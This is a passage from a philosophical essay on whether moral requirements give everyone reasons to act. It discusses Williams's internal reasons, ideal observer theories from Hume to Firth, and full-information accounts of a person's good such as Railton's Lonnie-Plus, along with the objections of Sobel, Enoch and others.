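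On Williams's account, people's reasons can come from their loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction and ways of evaluating things, as well as their desires, and none of these has to be selfish. In a case like Gauthier's, where ten people can each pay for a public good, a pure egoist has no reason to pay unless his own contribution will determine whether the good is provided. Someone with a sense of fairness has a reason to pay even when it won't, and Williams sees nothing irrational in having that sense.

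Deliberation also involves more than finding means to ends. A person who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. Someone with two conflicting aims may find a way to pursue both, or realise which matters more to him. Imagination can create a desire or destroy one, as when a man pictures in detail the promotion he has been working for and finds he no longer wants it.

### The argument from explanation

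Williams's example of an external claim comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army, because his male ancestors were all soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. Nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated, and his family would still insist on it even if they knew this.

Williams argues that if something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action. But the supposed external reason can't explain anything by itself, because it is meant to hold even while Owen has no motive to enlist. Coming to believe that family honour is a reason could explain his enlisting, but a man who believes that already has a motive, so an internal claim is now true of him.

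Owen's family might use stirring speeches to persuade him that he has a reason to enlist, but a defender of external reasons needs him to acquire that belief because he is considering the matter correctly. Williams concludes that the external claim must mean roughly that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever his motivations had been beforehand. He sees no way for this to be true, because rational deliberation has to start from some motive, and if one of Owen's existing motives could lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along.

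The argument is only as strong as its restriction on what counts as rational deliberation. Christine Korsgaard objected that nobody can doubt reason's power to motivate people without first having a view about what reasoning includes (recounted in Mason 2006, *Aretaic Appraisal and Practical Reasons*). If thinking clearly were enough to lead anyone to respect other people, Williams's condition would be met and everyone would have moral reasons. Williams says there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion", and he regards this vagueness as an advantage of his account. But it also makes it hard for him to be sure that a given person has no reason to be moral.

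### The husband who doesn't care

Williams's best-known case is a man who treats his wife badly. When someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, he asks what reason, hears "Because she is your wife", and replies that he doesn't care. Nothing in his motivations would lead him to change. In the passage, which Mason quotes, Williams is willing to call him ungrateful, selfish, sexist and brutal, and to say that things would be better if he were nicer, but refuses to say that he has a reason to be nicer. Williams had already said in his 1979 paper that charging someone like this with irrationality is "bluff".

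The main reply is that Williams has already conceded the point. T. M. Scanlon suggests that to be inconsiderate or cruel is to be unmoved by considerations that are reasons. We criticise people for motives they lack as well as for acting against the motives they have. Mason defends the same idea with Mr Elliot, a barrister in an E. M. Forster novel who can make people, especially poor people, wince by slightly changing his tone of voice. To call him unkind is partly to say that he ignores reasons not to enjoy this. Mason concedes to Williams that Elliot may be perfectly consistent and so need not be irrational. On this view, Williams wrongly assumes that everyone who ignores a reason is irrational.

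This seems a fair account of what most people mean by "cruel". Its drawback, which Mason accepts, is that Elliot may have reasons he is currently incapable of appreciating, so a person may be unable to do what he ought to do. Williams could also say that "cruel" describes how the husband treats his wife and how little her pain affects him, and that this description is true whether or not he has a reason to stop.

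John McDowell tried to explain what such a man is missing. As Bakhurst describes McDowell's 1978 reply to Foot, a considerate person who sees that her words have embarrassed someone sees a reason to apologise. She doesn't need a separate desire to be considerate, because seeing the reason is enough to make her want to apologise. An inconsiderate person doesn't see the situation that way. McDowell's *Might there be external reasons?* (1995) takes up Williams's question of how someone could come to see such a reason correctly without reasoning from motives he already had. McDowell answered that a good upbringing can bring a child to see it, and something like a conversion can do the same for an adult. Once a person sees the reason, it can explain what he does.

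This meets Williams's demand for an explanation, but Owen's family could likewise claim that Owen would see the importance of military honour if they had brought him up better. To show that the husband is blind and Owen is not, McDowell needs to know already which considerations are reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who tie a person's reasons to what would move an ideally virtuous person. That view may well be true, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to explain virtue in terms of reasons, and reasons in terms of goals.

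Blame causes Williams more trouble. In a passage that Gardner quotes in *Why Blame?*, he says that people think they can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to care about her. If blaming him implies that he had a reason to act differently, Williams has to find one. His solution, which Ng (2022) discusses in *Blame Without Reasons*, is that blame can be "proleptic", meaning that it treats the man as having a reason that the blame itself may help to give him. Most people want the respect of those they respect, so a husband who learns that his friends despise his conduct may acquire a motive to change. This solution works least well for a man who cares about nobody's opinion. He would be beyond blame, and Williams thinks we tend to regard such people as hopeless or dangerous instead. But most people would say that his indifference makes him more blameworthy.

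### Wrong for everyone, a reason for some

On Foot's and Williams's views, many moral judgements can still be true. The husband can be cruel, and the knave unjust, whatever either of them wants. These judgements do not depend on what the two men believe, and their criteria are the same for everyone. But whether they give someone a reason to act varies from person to person. Of the three conflicting claims, Foot rejects the first, that moral requirements give everyone a reason to comply.

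Williams takes no position on that claim. He doesn't assume that "he ought to do it" and "there is a reason for him to do it" mean the same thing, so his account of reasons doesn't settle whether moral facts exist. Foot can accept his account and still hold that they do, Harman can limit moral requirements to people who have reason to comply, and an error theorist can conclude that there are no moral requirements.

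People who care about the wife still have reasons to protect her, to help her leave, and to bring up their children to be unlike her husband. Williams says that we certainly have reason to encourage dispositions such as fairness in others, if only because we have them ourselves. But we may have nothing to say to the husband that would show him a reason of his own. His saying that he doesn't care does not prove that he has no such reason, because he may never have tried to imagine what it is like to be married to him, and Williams's test depends on what he would want if he did.

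## What an ideal observer or a fully informed self would want

If the husband did imagine his wife's life vividly, he might come to care about her, or he might only learn to hurt her more effectively. Other philosophers go further than Williams and imagine much larger improvements in a person's knowledge, imagination and reasoning, which they call *idealisation*. Some describe an *ideal observer*, an impartial and fully informed judge whose approval determines what is right. Others describe an *ideal advisor*, a fully informed and rational version of the person himself, whose wishes for him determine what is good for him or what he has reason to do. The observer is the more obvious source of moral verdicts, but the person has more reason to listen to the advisor.

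### The impartial spectator

Hume thinks that moral judgement begins with sympathy, our tendency to share other people's pleasures and pains. But we feel more sympathy for a neighbour than for a stranger, and more for a generous man with money to give than for an equally generous man whom bad luck has ruined. If people simply reported these feelings, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves when their own circumstances changed. Hume thinks they avoid this by taking up a common point of view and considering how someone's character tends to affect that person and the people around them. He compares this with eyesight, since distant objects look smaller and we allow for the distance when we judge their size.

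Sayre-McCord (1994) argues in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* that Hume wanted this common point of view to settle disagreements, so it has to be one that people can use, not that of an all-knowing judge. Two tenants who disagree about their landlord can both look at how he treats the families on his land, but neither can work out everything that will ever follow from his character. If they had to guess how someone who knew all that would react, their guesses would differ as much as their opinions already do.

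Adam Smith gave the spectator a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). On his account, we imagine ourselves in another person's place and approve of his feelings if they match the ones we imagine having. If a man flies into a rage because a waiter brought the wrong soup, we can't share his anger, so we disapprove of it. We also notice that other people judge us in the same way. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, people then learn that the bystanders who judge them may be misinformed or have something to gain. They want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so they imagine a fair and well-informed bystander and look at their own conduct through his eyes. Smith identifies this impartial spectator with conscience.

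If people construct an imagined spectator from their experience of their own society, the spectator may share its prejudices. Smith didn't mind this in matters of manners, where a degree of politeness that Russians admired would have seemed barbarous at the French court. Prejudice about slavery is more serious. Ben-Moshe suggests that impartiality can develop in two stages. People in a slaveholding society might first imagine a spectator who judges fairly between slaveholders, and later one who represents nobody in particular and so has no basis for excluding slaves from those he considers. Full impartiality requires the second stage, but a slaveholder may be content with the first. If he only wants to deserve the respect of other slaveholders, that goal doesn't require him to reach the second.

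### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth worked out the best-known modern version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He held that to call an act right or wrong is to say how any ideal observer would react to it. To decide what such an observer is like, he looked at what makes people think one person a better moral judge than another, and arrived at six characteristics:

1. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, because people judge badly when they don't know what happened or what will come of it. Firth couldn't include the moral facts as well. "Right" would then mean "what someone who knows what is right would approve of", which explains nothing.
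2. He imagines all these facts vividly. Firth mentions the suggestion that we treat strangers worse than brothers largely because we can't picture their joys and sorrows as clearly.
3. He is disinterested, meaning that he has no special stake in any particular person, group or thing, such as himself or his country. He can still want people in general to be happy.
4. He is dispassionate. He feels no jealousy, self-love or personal hatred, since these can distort a judgement even when the judge has nothing to gain.
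5. He is consistent, and so reacts in the same way whenever he considers the same act. Otherwise it could be right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.
6. He is in other respects a normal human being. Someone could have the first five characteristics and not react to anything at all.

Requiring omniscience looks excessive, since nobody needs to know the geology of Mars to judge a theft. Firth included it because he saw no way to pick out the relevant facts without going in a circle. A fact is relevant if knowing it would change the ideal observer's reaction, so we would need a full description of the observer before we could say which facts he has to know. Richard Brandt suggested starting with an impartial observer who has no information, then adding facts to see which ones change his reaction. As Campbell recounts in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), Firth replied that a fact can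 seem irrelevant to someone who doesn't know enough. If the observer hasn't heard that a man is engaged to one woman, he won't object on learning that the man has married another. Campbell repairs the proposal by adding the facts in every possible order, and counting a fact as relevant if it changes the observer's reaction in any of them. Nobody could carry out this procedure, but it works as a definition, and it removes Firth's reason for making the observer omniscient.

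Firth left love and compassion off his list of the ideal observer's traits. He thought they help a judge only because they tend to come with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell disagrees, because a vivid imagination doesn't guarantee concern for others. A vindictive person could use it to find better ways of harming them. If Campbell is right, Firth's observer objects to cruelty because he has a normal human psychology, and normal people object to it when nothing biases them. An equally informed and impartial observer with a different psychology might not. Campbell's own observer is certain to object, but only because Campbell defines him as benevolent, meaning that he cares about everyone's welfare for its own sake.

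For Firth, moral facts consist in how an ideal observer would react. They therefore depend on that observer's attitudes, but not on what anyone actually believes, and they are the same for all agents. If two ideal observers could react differently to an act, it would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition, because there would be no reaction that every ideal observer would have. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports that some defenders of the theory accept such disagreements, while others see no reason to expect them.

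Critics also say the definition is circular, because impartiality is itself a moral ideal. Taliaferro sets this objection against another, that impartiality may not be morally desirable at all. If philosophers can seriously disagree about that, impartiality is not an obvious moral ideal. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the definition is empty. But Firth still had to choose impartiality over traits such as loyalty, and he chose it because people regard impartial judges as better moral judges.

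A further worry is how anyone could know what the observer thinks. Firth said that any plausible account of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers that we only have to predict the observer's reactions, not share his point of view, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. We can be fairly sure that the observer would object to torture, and nobody has given any reason to think that his opinion of a white lie would depend on distant facts such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall is right about torture, but few people need an ideal observer to settle that case. Where decent and well-informed people disagree, they are likely to disagree about what the observer would say, which is the problem that Sayre-McCord raises.

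Even if everyone could predict the observer's reactions perfectly, the sensible knave could reply that he isn't an ideal observer and doesn't care what such an observer would think of him. He would find it harder to dismiss what he himself would want if he knew more.

### From an impartial judge to an improved self

The simplest desire-based account of a person's good, that whatever he wants is good for him, fails when someone wants to take a powerful drug without knowing what it will do to him in ten years. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reviews the usual revisions to this account. The person must have information about the drug and the other lives open to him, be able to understand it, and know what each of those lives would be like to live. He must also reason properly from his ends to the means.

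In *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good on the whole as what that person would now want if he correctly foresaw all the consequences of everything he could do, and fully imagined what they would be like. Sidgwick noted that this defines a person's good entirely in terms of facts, though some of them are hypothetical. He still preferred to define it as what the person would want if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only himself to consider. That definition relies on an "ought" of the sort that goal-based theorists hope to explain.

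John Rawls took up the first definition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), under the name *deliberative rationality*. For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection, given all the relevant facts and a clear idea of what it would be like to carry out each plan. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on lawns and in park squares. Rawls accepts that a life spent mainly counting grass is good for this man if, given his nature, he would still choose it after full reflection. To find principles of justice, Rawls instead imagined people choosing without knowing their own talents or social position, so that nobody could favour himself.

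Brandt, who had once defended a version of ideal observer theory, turned to the psychology of desire in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings all the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moments. Suppose a woman has avoided dogs since one bit her as a child. If she repeatedly reminded herself how rarely dogs bite, including when a friendly one walked past, her aversion would probably fade. A man who wants to be a surgeon only because his parents sneered at every other job might lose that desire in the same way.

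Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" uses only facts and logic, with no therapist telling people what to want. A desire counts as rational if the person still has it at the end. This makes the procedure attractive to anyone who wants to explain values without presupposing them. But if no amount of information can shift the woman's fear, the fear counts as rational, which is not what most people mean by the word.

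David Lewis applied the idea to value in general, rather than to one person's good, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. By valuing something, he meant wanting to want it. An addict who hates himself for craving a drug desires the drug but doesn't value it. Lewis's definition leaves room for dispute about who "we" are, which matters because people with different temperaments might value different things even after imagining them fully. He conceded that if a value, strictly speaking, has to appeal to everyone who is fully acquainted with it, then Mackie was right that there are no values. But he thought the things his theory describes come close enough to be called values.

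### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton also starts with a person's desires and corrects them with information. He imagines an ordinary man, A, and an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature that bear on them. He also has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless instrumental rationality. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

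Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is also dehydrated, but Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, does. Lonnie-Plus knows that milk is hard to digest and will make the dehydration worse, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and ease his homesickness too. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the fluids. If Lonnie-Plus had to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids rather than milk. So on Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though milk is what he wants.

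Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus would rely on in advising him, including Lonnie's dehydration, his digestion, his tastes and the drinks available to him. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis*, and says that they give Lonnie an *objective interest* in clear fluids. This interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them, and not the other way round.

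He compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. A perfectly informed physicist would be 20% confident that it will, but her confidence doesn't make the chance one in five. The physical facts make it one in five, and they also explain her confidence.

Many ideal observer theorists, including Kawall, hold that an act is right because the observer would approve of it. In Railton's theory, by contrast, Lonnie-Plus only detects what is good for Lonnie. The theory still needs him to pick out which of the countless facts about Lonnie form the basis for his good. Lonnie's dehydration is one of them because it would affect what Lonnie-Plus wants for him. Railton thinks that a general theory of how people's desires vary with their beliefs might one day identify these facts instead, and that we could then drop the imaginary advisor.

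On his definition, something is non-morally good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests. It is intrinsically good for them if they have that interest without reference to any other interest. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

People's circumstances and constitutions differ, so what is good for them can differ too. Railton accepts that, to flourish, some people may need things that the rest of us find wrong or repulsive. He would rather call a cruel pleasure morally bad than insist that it could never be part of anyone's good.

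Railton also wants facts about people's good to help explain what happens to them. He introduces another traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants better matched his interests. Their beliefs about their interests wouldn't explain the difference, since Lonnie would have felt just as ill even if he had been certain that he needed milk.

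Lonnie may eventually learn what to drink without understanding why it helps. After the milk makes him feel worse, he notices a familiar 7-Up sign at a small shop. He drinks several bottles that day and feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad and no longer wants milk. Railton thinks that such trial and error tends to bring people's wants closer to their interests, and he expects it to work best when the results are quick and easy to notice. Even so, it often fails, and he says that a person can live a normal lifespan without ever recognising some of his most fundamental interests.

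The example makes the theory look easier to apply than it is. Nearly everyone who feels sick wants to feel better, so there is little doubt about what Lonnie-Plus would want. It is much less clear what A+ would say to someone choosing between two careers or deciding whether to have children. Railton allows that A+ might find several options equally good. But some critics doubt that there is a single person A would become by knowing everything.

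### Why A+ gives advice and doesn't set an example

A simpler theory would say that what is good for A is whatever A+ wants for himself, but turning A into A+ changes some of the facts on which A's good depends. Philosophers call this mistake the *conditional fallacy*, a name Robert Shope introduced in 1978. The mistake is to define a feature of an actual situation by what would happen in an imagined one, when the imagined change would alter that feature.

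Suppose Lonnie has to find a pharmacy before it closes, in a city he doesn't know. A street map would obviously be good for him. On the simpler theory, however, whether it is good for him depends on whether Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want one. Lonnie-Plus wouldn't, because he already knows where every street and pharmacy is. The simpler theory therefore implies that a map is no good to Lonnie, even though Lonnie-Plus can do without one only because he isn't in Lonnie's position.

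On Railton's theory, we ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want if he had to walk around the city as Lonnie, knowing only what Lonnie knows. He would want a map. Railton makes the same point about information in general. A+, the fully informed version of a person A, has nothing left to learn and so presumably doesn't want more knowledge, but he might well want to want it if he were in A's place.

Failings other than ignorance cause the same problem. Suppose that a man can't stop drinking once he has had a glass of wine. A perfectly rational version of him could have one glass at a party, enjoy it and go home. The man would get drunk if he followed that example, so the rational version would advise him to stick to water or avoid the party. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self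 wants to tackle a complicated mathematical question, but this has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

Asking A+ for advice works only if he can put his own tastes aside, and Railton concedes that A+ may not be able to do so entirely. He compares this to a problem of measurement. An instrument can disturb what it measures, and a survey can change the preferences it records, but we allow for the disturbance rather than conclude that there was nothing to measure. Michael Smith uses such an advisor for a different purpose, to define what a person has reason to do.

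### From one person's good to what is right

An error theorist could accept all of this, because it concerns only what is good for a particular person. Railton then turns to moral rightness. He distinguishes moral judgements from others by noting that they mostly concern conduct that affects more than one person's interests, and that they don't automatically favour the strongest party. He concludes that moral standards are standards of rationality from a social point of view rather than an individual one.

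He defines the morally right as what we would rationally approve of if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Because we would be fully informed, the interests that count are people's objective interests rather than whatever they happen to want. Rationality is still instrumental, but its end is now the good of everyone affected. An act or practice is more or less right depending on how close it comes to this ideal.

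Suppose a factory owner can save £200,000 a year by emptying waste into a river from which 300 villagers drink. He lives far away and has no feelings about the villagers. His advisor, who knows exactly what the waste will do and that nobody will ever trace it, may still want him to dump it. Each villager's advisor wants that villager to have clean water. Someone who gave equal weight to the interests of all 301 people would weigh one man's extra wealth against the health of 300 others and disapprove of the dumping. The dumping is therefore wrong, even if it is good for the owner and he has no reason to stop.

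This calculation requires a way to compare different people's interests. Railton proposes that we ask whether we would care more about having one interest satisfied if we were the owner, or another satisfied if we were a villager. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly similar answers, and says that we already make such comparisons when we choose between courses of action that would leave us with different desires. The resulting theory resembles utilitarianism, because it requires us to bring about as much good as possible. But it counts whatever is good for each person, which need not be just happiness.

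None of the 301 advisors said that everyone should count equally. The owner's advisor wants what the owner would want for himself if he were fully informed. If there were only enough clean water for half the village, a villager's advisor might want her to be in the half that gets it. Most people care about somebody else, and their advisors will take that into account, but very few care about everyone equally. Adding up all the advisors' wishes doesn't give us equality either, because we first have to decide how much weight to give each one. We could weight them by wealth or by kinship to ourselves without being wrong about what is good for anyone.

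Railton bases the requirement to count everyone's interests equally on his view of what makes a standard a moral one. This is an additional premise, which he doesn't claim to derive from what any individual wants. He describes his accounts of goodness and rightness as proposals for reforming our concepts, and agrees that someone can always ask whether a practice that fits his definition of rightness really is right. He thinks we should judge the proposals by how well they fit the role of moral words in our lives and whether they help explain events such as social unrest.

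The economist John Harsanyi tried to reach a similar result from self-interest. As Campbell explains, Harsanyi imagined someone who has to rank societies while having an equal chance of being any of their members. In that position, the factory owner would forbid the dumping for purely selfish reasons, because the odds would be 300 to 1 that he would become a villager. Harsanyi's equal chances give everyone's interests equal weight, as Railton's equal counting does. But the owner knows who he is, and nothing in his own goals requires him to reason as if he might be someone else.

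Equal counting has one great advantage over Gauthier's bargain, because it protects people who have nothing to offer and pose no threat. A baby in the village counts as much as the factory owner. But Railton, unlike Gauthier, doesn't promise that each person gains by acting rightly. He says it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve neither his present ends nor his objective interests. Everything his theory counts is good for somebody, and so depends on what somebody would want. But whether an act is right for a given agent doesn't depend on that agent's goals in particular, so Railton can apply the moral "ought" to the knave and the factory owner.

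He thinks it is better to change the way we live so that acting rightly conflicts less often with a person's own ends than to pretend that reason demands moral conduct of everyone. For example, the villagers might have more success with the factory owner if the law made him take his own drinking water from just below the factory's outlet.

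## Whether a fully informed self could exist, and why its advice would count

Railton's Lonnie-Plus only has to know about milk and dehydration to advise a traveller with an upset stomach. Advising someone who is choosing between two ways of life takes much more knowledge, and several philosophers doubt that anyone could have it.

### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that we can't define people's good by what they would prefer if they were fully informed. He starts from the claims that nobody can judge certain lives without having lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

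Suppose Ruth is nineteen and has to choose between entering a convent and training as a barrister. Call her fully informed self Ruth-Plus. If descriptions can't convey some of what matters in the two lives, such as what forty years of daily prayer would be like, Ruth-Plus has to live both.

If she lives them one after the other, remembering each, and is a barrister first, she will enter the convent with a lifetime's memories of courtrooms and dinner parties, whereas Ruth would enter it as a girl who has hardly left home. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls a simpler example from his earlier work. A person can't find out what all her possible first kisses would be like by trying them in turn, because after one kiss she can no longer have a first one.

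Perhaps, then, Ruth-Plus forgets each life before she starts the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. In their 2013 summary of Sobel's objections, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 describe two difficulties with this version. First, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. Ruth-Plus may have found the evening service deeply peaceful when she was a nun, but it may seem dull now that she remembers it with the mind of someone who was also a sceptical barrister for forty years. Second, the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody who stayed sane would be similar enough to Ruth to speak for her.

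Sobel also points out that people's outlooks change as they age. There is one Ruth-Plus for Ruth at nineteen and another for Ruth at fifty, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing their wishes against each other.

Finally, Ruth-Plus may find Ruth's existence so limited that she thinks Ruth would be better off dead. A healthy person might feel the same about living with severe brain damage, because she compares it with the life she has now. But Ruth hasn't lost anything, so Ruth-Plus would be measuring her own loss rather than how good Ruth's life is. This is awkward for Railton, who asks what the advisor would want if he were to find himself in the actual person's place. Railton could reply that Ruth-Plus should ignore her horror at the loss. But then she needs a way to tell which of her reactions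 to ignore, and more information may not give her one.

Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, an online commentary on Sobel's argument, replies that the worries about the advisor going mad or wishing the actual person dead rest on the assumption that she has ordinary human weaknesses. Gwern also thinks Sobel asks too much in requiring an advisor who never makes a mistake, since any way of judging lives will sometimes go wrong. Whether this helps depends on the advisor's role. If Ruth-Plus only detects what is good for Ruth, as on Railton's theory, she can be a useful guide even if she is sometimes wrong. But if her wishes make things good for Ruth, she cannot be wrong about Ruth's good, and any confusion in those wishes would change what is good for Ruth.

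Gwern also describes two theses from 2006 that defend the advisor. Anton Tupa argues that the advisor can judge a life by knowing facts about it, without knowing what it feels like. This is hard to reconcile with how often people who have read a great deal about parenthood are surprised by how much it matters to them. Stephen Campbell imagines an advisor who experiences the possible lives, compares them in pairs and awards points to the winners. He expects the ranking to be "accurate, even if not perfectly precise". But his advisor ranks lives by how satisfying they feel. If Ruth would rather have a hard life in God's service than a more satisfying one, she can't use this ranking to decide what to do.

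A reader of Gwern's commentary suggests a more modest defence. A theory of what is good for Ruth needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness needn't sort every head into bald or not bald. If some well-informed versions of her would recommend the convent and others the bar, perhaps neither life is better for her. That seems right when both lives are good in their own way. It would be harder to accept if it were true of most important decisions, since people most want advice about those.

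### How the facts reach the advisor

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman raised a problem that arises even for small choices. He argued that what a person wants depends on the medium in which the facts are presented as well as on the facts. A man deciding whether to give up meat can read a report about a slaughterhouse or watch a film of it. The two might contain the same facts but leave him with different desires. Brandt wanted the information to be vivid, but a roast dinner can be presented as vividly as a frightened cow. Even if we show the man everything in every medium, we still have to decide how long he should spend on each.

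Velleman adds that no human being can know everything. A person's mind would have to change a great deal to hold all the facts, and many different changes would make this possible. If different changes would produce different desires, there is no single answer to what that person would want if they knew everything.

Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), as Gwern reports it, raises more practical objections. It would take lifetimes to learn enough, and a person's judgement of what is good might change with each new piece of information. Loeb thinks that requiring only the science of the person's own day would make people's good depend implausibly on when they live. Smoking might then have been good for a man who enjoyed it in 1900 and bad for a man just like him in 2000, even if it gave both cancer.

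Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that complete knowledge would prevent an agent from deliberating. Someone who knows everything also knows what she is going to do. If she is certain of it because she knows the state of her brain and the laws that govern it, she has no reason to ask herself what to do.

An obvious response is to withhold this one fact from her because it is irrelevant. Baker replies that this begs the question. Theorists such as Michael Smith explain reasons in general by what a fully informed agent would choose. For them, a fact is relevant if knowing it would affect what she is disposed to do, and knowing her own future choice would affect that. Baker doesn't claim that the argument also defeats theories like Railton's, which concern only what is good for a person or what is morally right.

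### Whether the actual person should listen

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), shares Sobel's doubt that one mind could appreciate very different lives and still have its own personality with which to choose between them. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, sets out a separate argument that would apply even if such a mind were possible. What is good for someone has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not share her advisor's concerns.

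Norlin illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If she lacks empathy herself, she may not care that an empathetic version of her would want her to be kinder. In the same way, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want her to.

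In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, and that full information would change those motives in beneficial ways. This is a good answer if the blunt friend wishes she were more considerate, because she then has a reason of her own to listen to a more considerate advisor. If she is happy being blunt, it is less clear by whose standard the change would be beneficial.

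Shemmer doubts that we can rely on the advisor to wish the actual person well. Suppose the advisor wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the man he advises. We would conclude that the advisor has a perverse desire to see the man suffer, not that hard work is good for the man. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent doesn't help, because a benevolent person wants what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to define what that is.

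Railton has a partial answer, because he asks the advisor to imagine being about to take the man's place. The advisor would then be choosing the hard work for himself. But in another of Shemmer's cases, the advisor has undergone a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. This advisor might well want to be devout in the man's place too, and the man, who has no faith, could reasonably ignore him.

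Norlin suggests giving the advisor less knowledge. Rosati argues against an advisor who knows everything, but she might accept one who knows only as much as the actual person could know and is free of emotional distress. It would be much easier to recognise such an advisor as oneself. But if we also limit him to what people knew at the time, he would have had no grounds to advise against cigarettes in 1900. Giving the advisor more knowledge improves his advice on such matters but makes it less obvious that he speaks for the person he is advising.

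In some cases, more information may not help. In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Hawkins discusses Celie, the main character in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*. Celie's husband beats her, makes her work in his fields and constantly tells her that she is stupid and ugly. She stays for years, although she could have left at any time. Learning how other women live might not have persuaded her to leave sooner, because she had come to believe that someone like her couldn't expect much from life.

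Hawkins concludes that some of the attitudes that need correcting are evaluative. A theorist could give Celie-Plus more self-respect as well as more knowledge, and her advice would surely improve. But the theorist would then be deciding how Celie ought to value herself, when the aim was to find out what is good for her from her own point of view.

### The watch and the ice cream

Even if we solved these problems and knew exactly what Ruth-Plus would want, we could still ask why that should matter to a theory built on Ruth's desires. David Enoch raised this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and you would have no such reason to check it.

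Correcting Ruth's desires makes sense in the same way if they are a means of detecting what is good for her. But many goal-based theorists hold that desires make things good. Enoch asks why, in that case, they don't simply use the desires she has. He suspects that they begin with actual desires, notice that this gives terrible results, and add full information to improve the results. He grants for the sake of argument that the results are then right. But many theories could be made to give the right results, so he thinks a theory needs something more in its favour.

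Lewis pointed out that people try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it is good. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that value is there to be discovered. He doesn't apply his argument to theorists who admit they are revising our ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that this exception covers Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton, which leaves Enoch with a much weaker conclusion.

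Sobel also offers a justification that he says Enoch overlooked. Someone who has never tried pineapple may have no desire for it but would love it if he tried it. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. With full information, she would know what the marriage would really be like, and if she still wanted it, she would want the marriage itself. On this view, information matters because it connects desires with their objects, which is a reason that someone who starts from desires can accept.

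Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can do all this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. There is already a fact about what each flavour would be like for her, and the precautions help her discover it. But there needn't be a further fact, independent of her reactions, about which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a test whose outcome is so hard to predict.

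This is a good answer to Enoch's question about the watch, though Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It works best for choices like ice cream because, as Norlin says in explaining Rosati's argument, eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, whereas choosing a way of life can change what she is able to appreciate. Sobel accepts that his justification for idealising is only as good as the forecast. If idealisation can't give Ruth an accurate idea of what the two lives would be like, that justification fails, and in 1994 he had argued that it can't. He leaves the problem open in 2009, though he still thinks that theories based on informed desires are the most plausible available.

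### Using the desires people already have

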